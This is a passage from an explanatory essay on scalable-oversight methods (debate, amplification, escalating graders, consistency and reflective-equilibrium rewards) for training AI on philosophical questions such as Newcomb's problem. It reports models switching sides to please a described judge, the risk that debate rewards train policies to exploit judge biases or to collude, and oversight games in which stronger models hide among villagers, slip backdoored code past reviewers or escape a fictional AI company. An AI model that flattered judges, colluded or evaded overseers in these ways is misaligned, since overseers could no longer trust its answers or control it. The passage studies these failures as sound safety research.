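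Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, doubts that this reading extends to questions of value. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he argues that people are often wrong about what they want. A developer would need the judgment of an ideal version of the judge, who doesn't exist. Michael calls this the "idealization gap" and says nobody knows how to bridge it.

The verdict may also show only that one debater was more persuasive, even if neither lied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can choose how the judge interprets truthful evidence. One debater can say that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while the other can say that everyone who takes one box leaves a thousand dollars behind. Both statements are true, but they push the judge toward opposite answers.

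Some tests help to tell these readings apart without an answer key, though a verdict can pass all of them and still be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it still swings back and forth at the end, the verdict is a poor prediction of what the judge would think after hearing more. A developer can also make the debaters swap sides, because a model that wins from either side is winning by skill. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses job applications, where nobody knows for certain which applicants deserve a reply, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether a name sounds Black or white. Similarly, a verdict on Newcomb's problem shouldn't depend on who spoke last.

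### Newcomb's problem as a debate

Applying debate to philosophy requires assuming that false claims are easier to refute than to defend, that a dispute narrows to a point the judge can settle, and that the judge's starting views don't decide the result. Newcomb's problem gives reason to doubt all three.

Suppose Alice defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Bob defends taking one. Bob could use arithmetic to refute the claim that two-boxers usually end up richer, and Alice could refute the claim that taking one box makes the million appear by pointing out that the predictor has already acted. But neither debater needs to make these easily refuted claims. Both sides have held out against able opponents since 1969, so whichever conclusion is false has not been easy to refute.

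The dispute narrows to whether a choice should be judged by what it causes or by what it is evidence for. Alice might then describe a gene that causes both a love of chess and early heart attacks. Giving up chess would be evidence of a longer life but wouldn't lengthen it, so a judge who thinks giving it up would be silly has a reason to side with her. Bob can answer with a case that favours him. Unlike the debate in the prime-counting game, which ended on whether 9 is prime, this one ends on an intuition that the judge can report but cannot check.

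A single line of argument may also be the wrong format. Many philosophers would weigh their reactions to several cases, so losing the argument over one case would not settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

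When judging a debate on Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers will each tend to favour arguments for what they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate would correct the mistakes of strong judges and make those of weak judges worse. A developer can't identify strong judges by their verdicts on this problem, because that would require knowing the answer.

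### Debates on subjective questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare experiment on questions with no agreed answer. The researchers took lying to mean defending what one believes to be false, so testing whether lying is hard requires measuring the debaters' beliefs.

The researchers collected 300 questions, mostly short moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The rest were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question several times and also answered reworded versions of it. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent and treated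 each model's usual answer as its belief. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the fairest format, both debaters spoke simultaneously in each round and each model argued both sides.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, without being told which matched that model's beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, though the researchers don't know whether this applies to models.

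Another explanation for the difference in persuasiveness is that the judge already agreed with one side. Across repeated debates on one question, with different models on each side, the judge tended to favour the same position. The last column of the table shows how much agreement coin flips would produce over the same number of verdicts.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Coin flips |
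|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser questioned by the judge | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debaters speak in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debaters speak simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The debaters and the judge probably learned similar moral views from similar training data, so a model arguing for its own belief would often have been telling the judge what the judge already thought. Carro and colleagues believe the judge's prior views played a substantial part, but they did not record its opinion before the debates. They therefore can't rule out that one side had better arguments, which is likely on the easier questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe.

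On the remaining questions, it mattered which model was debating. Six pairs of models debated 145 questions, making 870 contests, but only 185 had a clear winner in the simultaneous format. GPT-o3 won roughly 70 per cent of those it took part in. Each model had argued both sides, so these verdicts measured persuasive skill. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second, by a significant margin in all but one pairing.

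Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

A developer who rewarded wins and let the policy choose its side would probably train it to guess the judge's opinions. Assigning sides prevents this, but it makes the policy practice defending claims it believes are false and rewards it for being assigned the popular side. A developer could correct for popularity by holding each debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and rewarding only the difference between the two results. Going by the 185 clear results out of 870, most pairs of debates would then provide no training signal.

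### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Two studies measured judges' beliefs before a debate and tested whether the debate changed them. They show how much a judge's starting view affects the result. Both used questions with known answers, so they cannot show whether debate leads to the truth in philosophy.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic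 passenger flight. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Study and judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
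| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), all | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), all | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped people in both studies, including the sceptics. In the COVID-19 study, it helped mainly by keeping people from giving up correct answers. When a participant started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for a false one, the participant gave up the right answer about half the time. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. In the 2026 study, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for everyone. But even after a debate, judges in that study did only a little better than guessing.

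Carro and colleagues tested language models as judges, with mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a change just short of statistical significance. The researchers then used prompts to give the models true or false general beliefs. Debate raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when it had a true belief and lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when it had a false one, widening the gap from 78 points to 85. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons.

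Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. A decision theorist judging a debate on Newcomb's problem already knows the standard arguments on both sides, so the debaters may have little to add. A newcomer might benefit more, but would be easier to mislead.

The studies also suggest a test for debate on conceptual questions. A developer could have committed one-boxers and two-boxers judge the same debates and state their confidence before and after. If the two groups moved closer together, the debates would be doing more than confirming the judges' existing views. If they moved apart, as the two versions of Sonnet 4 did, the reward would depend mostly on which judges the developer had hired.

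In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, considers how to limit the damage from a judge's errors when nobody knows where they are. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Alice tries to prove a claim, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument holds up under every such set of changes. If her case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem depends on the judge agreeing that choices should be evaluated by what they cause, Bob can overwrite that answer and she loses. A one-boxer who had to prove the opposite would lose in the same way, so the protocol would leave the question open.

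In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replies that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which he admits is not ideal. Dai also worries that the answers relevant to any one question may be so small a fraction of all answers that Bob could overwrite them all. The protocol would then reject good arguments on narrow questions along with bad ones.

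### Centuries of argument without a verdict

Philosophers have in effect been holding debates for centuries, with better-informed judges and far more time than any training run could provide, and they still disagree about free will and the basis of morality. The PhilPapers survey found no majority for either answer to Newcomb's problem. A judge who reads a 1,200-word transcript seems unlikely to do better. This is a strong reason not to treat a verdict as evidence of truth. It also makes the verdict a weaker prediction of a judge's considered view, because professional philosophers have considered these questions at length and still reach different answers.

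A defender of debate can reply that debaters can produce useful work without reaching a shared conclusion. Spencer and Wells, for example, offered a new defence of two-boxing without settling Newcomb's problem. Debate training might likewise produce arguments that have survived strong opposition, even if the judge never learns which conclusion is true. However, those arguments would have been tested only against particular opponents and before a particular judge.

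The reply also requires a game that can end without a winner on the main question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so they could express low confidence when a debate taught them little. Irving and colleagues go further and propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. On Newcomb's problem, Alice could claim that the choice depends on a principle neither side can establish. Bob would beat her only with an argument that settled the question for the judge.

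Such a rule needs careful balancing, since debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to say that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues expect that a developer would notice if this happened. The opposite failure, in which debaters confidently answer questions they should have left open, would be harder to detect.

### Paying for arguments instead of verdicts

If the aim of debate is to produce tested arguments, a developer could reward those arguments directly. A critic might earn points for an objection the judge still finds strong after the defender's best reply, whichever side the judge favours overall. This resembles Cooper and colleagues' ratings of critiques, except that the defender replies before the judge gives a score.

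Concessions could earn a reward too. Suppose the critic wins a point from the defender if the judge upholds an objection, and loses a point to the defender if the judge rejects it. A defender who concedes at once loses only half a point. If the judge will uphold the objection with probability p, contesting it is worth

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

points to the defender, while conceding is worth −0.5. The defender does better to concede whenever p is above 0.75, and the critic gains nothing by raising objections that the judge will probably reject. But p is the probability that the judge will be convinced, not the probability that the objection is sound, so the scheme would still teach the policy to exploit the judge's biases.

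The concession must also lower the defender's reward. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters could gain by appearing honest, they could collude by making statements that sound consistent but are both false. They propose two other changes to the reward. The first is to give one debater a score anywhere from −1 to 1 and the other its negative, so that a losing debater has less reason to gamble on a misleading argument. The second is to treat each round as a contest between a new pair of agents, so that no agent has to defend an earlier mistake. The judge would then have to assess individual statements, which may be harder than deciding who won.

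No published experiment appears to have trained a model with any of these rewards on conceptual questions. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues trained no models, and its prompts forbade debaters to concede or abandon their side. When the same group reviewed earlier debate experiments in 2026, it cited only that study for subjective questions. A first test would not require training. Researchers could have models debate the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset and check whether human experts rated the surviving objections highly.

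## Breaking questions into parts and building stronger judges

Debate relies on two opponents to expose each other's mistakes to a weak judge. A developer could also make the judge stronger. A person who can't assess a long argument about free will on their own might manage it with several assistants who each examine one small part. If the assistants are copies of the model in training, they become more useful as the model improves.

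This plan depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or models can answer a large question by answering many small ones, with each answerer seeing only a little of the context. For example, someone checking a premise might not know which conclusion it supports. Amplification applies the hypothesis to training. A person or model delegates subquestions to copies of a model, and the group serves as a stronger answerer or judge.

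### How the training loop works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H and the model X. Training runs four processes at the same time:

1. H receives a question and puts a subquestion to X. After seeing the reply, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H writes a final answer. The researchers record every step.
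2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the way H chooses subquestions and combines the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with help from copies of X.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

X's answers are random at first, so H works alone and X learns to copy H's answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones for X to answer, and X learns those answers too. As this repeats, X keeps improving, and H with X's help stays slightly ahead of X alone.

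The signal rewards agreement with the assisted answer. Nobody supplies a correct answer, and the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H divides questions and weighs the replies. Agreement might be a sign of good reasoning because a person who has looked into the parts of a question will usually answer it better than one who hasn't. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many applications the assisted person would act as a judge, supplying a reward for X to maximise. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safety check in which the person and copies of the model inspect the model as it changes during training.

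The 2018 experiments used five small computing tasks, with a program in place of the person who would divide up the questions. In one task, a rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to say where an item would be after, say, 40 moves. The program asked where the item would be after 20 moves, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly with amplification as with training on correct answers, though amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers concede that this doesn't show whether people can divide up interesting real questions.

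### People who consult copies of themselves

Suppose Hannah has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would with the machine's help. Its answers come from an imaginary Hannah who can consult another imaginary Hannah, and so on without end. This idealised limit of amplification is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

Training can only approach the limit. If Hannah asks three subquestions each time, the first round teaches the model to imitate Hannah working alone. The second round teaches it to imitate Hannah with three assistants, a group of four, and the third a group of 13. After n perfect rounds, the group has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people, which is 29,524 after ten rounds. If each person spent ten minutes on a question, the group would do about 4,900 hours of thinking.

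HCH is attractive for conceptual questions because it defines an answer without needing ground truth. The answer is what Hannah would conclude with far more thought than she has time for. A Kantian's HCH might still disagree with a utilitarian's. A tree of Hannahs also differs from one Hannah who thinks for 4,900 hours. The single Hannah would learn as she went and might come to see the question differently, whereas each copy in the tree starts afresh and passes only a short answer back up.

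### Dividing up Newcomb's problem

If Hannah had to say whether to take one box or both, she might begin with the subquestions below.

| Subquestion | Answer | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What does each choice pay under each forecast? | Four amounts of money | Yes, from the description |
| What can each choice expect if the predictor is right 99 times in 100? | 990,000 dollars for one box, 11,000 for both | Yes, by calculation |
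| Can the choice change what is in the opaque box? | No, because the predictor has already acted | Yes, from the description |
| What do causal and evidential decision theory recommend? | Both boxes and one box, respectively | Yes, from the definitions |
| Does it count against two-boxers that they usually end up poorer? | Disputed | No |
| Should a choice depend on what it causes or on what it is evidence for? | Disputed | No |

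A copy that received the last question could divide it again, for example by asking what each theory says about the gene that causes both a love of chess and heart attacks. Anyone could check the answer, but how much an intuition about that case should count against a theory is another conceptual question. Dividing the question further shows exactly where the two sides disagree but does not resolve the disagreement.

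Some mistakes are also invisible to anyone who sees only one part. Suppose one copy considers whether two-boxers come out ahead, given whatever is in the opaque box, and replies that they always do, by $1,000. Another considers which group comes out ahead on average and replies that one-boxers do, by $979,000. Both are right, but Hannah receives two replies that seem to contradict each other. She has to notice that "ahead" means something different in each, and neither copy can help her, because each saw only one use of the word.

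Limited context has one clear advantage here. A copy that judges the chess case without knowing that it bears on Newcomb's problem can't adjust its verdict to protect a view about the boxes. Amplification would therefore reward essays with correct calculations and fairly unbiased judgments about cases, but on the disputed questions it would reward agreement with Hannah.

### Arguments judged one step at a time

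The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when no judge sees all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations from the review. A different expert chose quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step unlikely, the method rejected the whole claim.

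The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

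Even the best version missed more than half of the true claims. Ought also chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave accuracies from 55 to 67 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims whether or not they were true.

With one fixed cut-off, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but other parts of the review made it clear that they were older, which no short quotation could show. The method also rejected some true claims because their support was spread over a whole paragraph. For example, a reader can tell from a sympathetic description of a character's bad day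 that the critic liked the film, though the critic doesn't say so in any single sentence.

Philosophical writing is often like this. A premise may look harmless on its own and become doubtful only because of how the author uses it ten pages later. The test also had favorable conditions, since there was a review to quote from and an expert who had read all of it.

### Relays and book summaries

In 2018, another test of factored cognition had people solve programming problems in relay, with each player working for ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes spent the whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime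 numbers. One of the organisers thought the results showed little about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the poor performance.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied decomposition to a much larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They cut each novel into short passages and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them, first on human examples and then with reinforcement learning on human preferences. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. The people comparing summaries at each level had not read the book, which made each comparison more than 50 times cheaper than if they had needed to read it.

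About 5 per cent of the books received summaries as good as those written by people. The rest often left out important details or missed the broader context. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir by a version of the model without reinforcement learning interrupts its account of his career to mention a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then turns to oil supplies. Each fact might belong in a summary of its own passage, but nobody working only from that passage could judge how much it mattered to the book.

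Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to summarise books. It still has a purpose in training, because people can't read everything a model writes. Chu and colleagues improved results by training a judge to prefer answers assembled from separately solved parts, which is somewhat encouraging.

### Critiques of critiques

Critiques can also help a judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer is often easier than finding it. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered directly. Others read two people's answers, explained which reasoning was better and gave their own answer. A third group also read two of those critiques and did the same.

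A critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five direct answers, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among five people.

| Subject | One direct answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
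| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Much of the apparent gain comes from the extra effort. The benefit over voting is largest in mathematics, at almost nine points. On visual puzzles it is only 1.6 points, or one question out of 64.

People judging a model's work improved less steadily. On difficult mathematics questions, participants scored 43.8 per cent alone, and the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 scored 63.3. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3. The score fell to 65.6 when they also read critiques of those critiques, though this was still higher than the model's.

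The gains were smallest when models judged other models. When a smaller Qwen model saw one right answer and one wrong one, its critique reached the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time. When both answers were wrong, it found the right one only 1.1 per cent of the time, so it was mostly choosing between the answers it was given. A critic of an essay on free will could similarly weigh two objections carefully and never think of a third. Newer models may do better, but Wen, Lou and colleagues used only questions with answer keys, so their results don't show whether a critique of a philosophical critique is easier to judge.

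### Can insight be divided?

Some philosophical work doesn't seem to break down into small tasks. Dividing "What is knowledge?" into easy questions doesn't lead anyone to the stopped clock example, in which a person looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A subquestion that asks for an example of a true and reasonable belief that isn't knowledge already contains most of the insight, and answering it is the hard part. H also needs taste to decide which subquestions are worth asking.

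Christiano and colleagues can reply that the method uses decomposition only to produce training data. The trained model answers directly and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. A single copy might also think of the clock in one step, especially if thousands of copies tried and others sorted their suggestions. This answers the objection only if some copy could already have the insight and the others would recognise it. Amplification would then find insight the model already had rather than create it.

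Critics also point out that companies often fail to divide mental work into small independent jobs, despite strong financial reasons to do so. A business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law would write alone, because neither can tell the other everything that matters. Ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but only by talking constantly until each understands much of the others' work. Replacing them with 100 people who each have a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project.

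Defenders reply that copies of one model would share the same goal, so they wouldn't compete with one another for personal advantage. A developer could also design one elaborate way of working and use it for every copy. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies don't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10 per cent better than one, the model can learn from their work, and the gains can build up over many rounds.

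The relay players all wanted to solve the problem and still lost their time to reading notes, so shared goals are not enough. The argument about small gains is better, but it assumes that the assisted answer is an improvement. Researchers can check that in mathematics. On a conceptual question, however, the assisted answer could be 10 per cent worse in every round and the training would look the same. An alarming or memorable claim might also pass up the tree more easily than a dull correct one, even if every copy was sincere.

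Errors also compound. If every question splits into three and this continues for four levels, the tree contains 121 answers. If each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 30 per cent. Putting each question to three copies of the model and taking the majority answer raises this to 96 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would remove careless slips but not confusion about evidence and causes.

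### The escalating ladder

Amplification makes a judge stronger by adding copies of it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a plan called the escalating ladder, which replaces the judge with a better one at each stage. Philosophers grade a first model's competence, and the developer trains it until it is somewhat better than most of them. That model grades a second, which grades a third, and so on.

The plan assumes that each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good without being able to match him, and that it would be surprising if this ability stopped abruptly at some level, though it might. The example gives the assumption less support than it seems to, because Parfit's readers have decades of other philosophers' replies to guide them, while a grader reading a new model's first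 essays would have none.

Two experiments already described also count against the ladder's assumption that judgment improves along with writing. Claude Opus 4.5 was a much more lenient judge than people were in the Counterexample Game, and the tournament of moral arguments didn't make the model a better judge.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders as a safeguard and trusting the conclusions they converge on. A stricter version would start one ladder with one-boxers as graders and another with two-boxers. If both ladders led to the same view of Newcomb's problem, the starting graders' opinions could not explain the agreement, but the models might still agree because they learned from similar text.

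### How oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about 91 per cent of games. They had models of different strengths play four games and estimated how the results changed with ability. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 points stronger, using intermediate models if those helped.

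| Game | Aim of the stronger model | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win the judge over | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers trying to identify it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Slip a hidden fault past a reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall as the gap grows. The result for debate is no real exception, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

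The calculation with intermediate models closely resembles the escalating ladder. Each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)),

where O is the overseer's rating at the game and S is the stronger model's. Suppose the final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point at the game for both roles. The table compares a game that favours neither side with one that gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, enough to beat an equally capable opponent 97 per cent of the time.

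| Number of steps | Even game | Game favouring the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 58% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer, and beyond a certain number they do harm. For the ladder, the overseer's advantage is how much easier it is to recognise good philosophy than to produce a convincing imitation. Nobody has measured this, but a developer could estimate it by having older models rate critiques written by newer ones and comparing the ratings with those of experts. Even with the large advantage in the table, the ladder would fail more than a third of the time.

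Engels and colleagues caution that their games are simple and that they prompted models to deceive, whereas a realistic test might train them to. They also treat the steps as independent, which would not hold on a ladder of philosophers and models, because each grader learns from the previous grader's grades. If the first philosophers slightly overrated elegant prose, every model after them could inherit the preference, and no later grader would have reason to object.

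## Rewarding consistency and reflective equilibrium

A chain of graders can pass the first grader's mistakes on to all the others. Instead of using graders, a developer could compare a model's answers with one another. If a model recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on Monday and one box on Tuesday, at least one answer is wrong. A program can detect the conflict without assuming a decision theory, but it can't determine which answer to give up.

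### Four kinds of consistency

A training objective could reward several different things under the name of consistency.

| What the developer rewards | What a program compares | How a model could pass and still reason badly |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer under rewording | Answers to several versions of one question | Reciting one side's standard case every time |
| Logical coherence | Claims that cannot all be true | Holding false claims that fit together |
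| Probabilistic coherence | Credences in related claims | Being sure of a wrong theory and of everything it implies |
| Fit between principles and cases | A principle and verdicts on the cases it covers | Keeping a bad principle and accepting its worst results |

Consistency under rewording is the easiest kind to test, because a model can write the different versions itself. But the developer has to make sure that they all ask the same question. For example, if a new version of Newcomb's problem makes the predictor right only half the time, an evidential decision theorist should change their answer. Consistency is also weak evidence of skill. In the tournament of moral arguments, the model's verdicts became more consistent but no better.

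A model can also be consistent by keeping its answer when challenged. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes training models against counterarguments that they generate themselves. Eleven leading models then challenged their correct answers. The training reduced the share of correct answers they gave up by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 points for Gemma-2 9B. This is an improvement when the original answer is right, but nobody can confirm that on a conceptual question, and never yielding to objections is no better than always yielding.

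### Three credences that don't fit together

Probabilistic coherence is the most exact of the four, but it settles little, as an example using the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a player faces an exact copy of themselves, the game resembles Newcomb's problem, because the player's choice is excellent evidence of the copy's choice but doesn't cause it.

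Suppose a model has these credences:

- 0.8 that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem;
- 0.7 that if one should take both boxes, one should defect against an exact copy;
- 0.2 that one should defect against an exact copy.

The conditional claim is false only if one should take both boxes but should not defect. A credence of 0.7 in it therefore leaves 0.3 for that combination. The model gives taking both boxes 0.8 in total, so the remaining 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 must go to taking both boxes *and* defecting. Its credence in defecting has to be at least 0.5, and it is only 0.2. (If the 0.7 is a conditional probability, the minimum is higher still, at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.)

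A developer could penalise the model by the size of the shortfall, which is 0.3 here. The table shows three ways to remove the penalty.

| Repair | Take both boxes | If so, defect | Defect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Accept defecting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doubt two-boxing | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Deny the link | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each repair changes one number by 0.3, so a rule favouring small changes would not distinguish between them either. A convinced causal decision theorist would accept defecting, while someone who finds it absurd to betray their own copy would doubt two-boxing. Denying the link is reasonable only if the model explains how the two puzzles differ, but it would earn the same reward without explaining this. Training would probably reinforce whichever repair the model happened to try most often.

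The model could also stay coherent without taking a position by setting all three credences to 0.5. Researchers apply similar checks to forecasts, but they can eventually compare forecasts with what happened to see which were good.

### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which belief to revise. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* recounts that Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic in 1955 and John Rawls named it in 1971. Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences they accept, and vice versa. When a rule and an inference conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. Rawls applied the same idea to principles of justice and judgments about what is just.

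*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes someone who believes that people should maximise average well-being, then hears an argument that eugenics would do so, but finds eugenics intuitively wrong. They can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for now, change the principle, or decide that the case differs enough from those the principle was meant to cover that the principle doesn't apply.

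Rawls held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular cases up to formal conditions on what could count as a moral view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgments differ from principles in that judgments express what someone actually thinks, while principles are attempts to represent that outlook.

An equilibrium between principles and judgments alone is narrow, and it might only make a person's prejudices consistent. Norman Daniels and others therefore defend a wide equilibrium, which also includes background theories from science and philosophy. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) describes these theories as giving independent support to the judgments and principles. For the three credences, a theory of causation might explain why evidence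 about a copy's choice should or shouldn't guide one's own. That explanation would be a reason, independent of the credences themselves, to favor one repair.

Carlsmith compares this process to the way a trained model generalises. People's judgments about familiar cases are like training data, and philosophy is partly an attempt to extend those judgments to new kinds of cases.

### Turning the method into a score

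Descriptions of reflective equilibrium are often too vague to program. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered this complaint with a formal model. It contains a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, along with the logical links between them. An agent has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The score is

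Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀),

where C₀ is the set of commitments the agent started with and the three weights add up to 1.

- **Account** measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as an error of 1, and each implication of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted counts as 0.3.
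- **Systematicity** is highest for a theory with a single principle. It falls as the number of principles grows in proportion to what they imply.
- **Faithfulness** falls when the agent denies or drops a starting commitment. New commitments cost nothing.

Beisbart and colleagues score account and faithfulness by adding up the errors, dividing by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations), and subtracting the square of the result from 1. Because of the squaring, small mismatches lower the score only slightly, while large ones lower it much more.

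The agent first finds the theory that gives the highest score with its current commitments. It then keeps that theory and finds the commitments that give the highest score, and it repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score never falls, and the process always ends.

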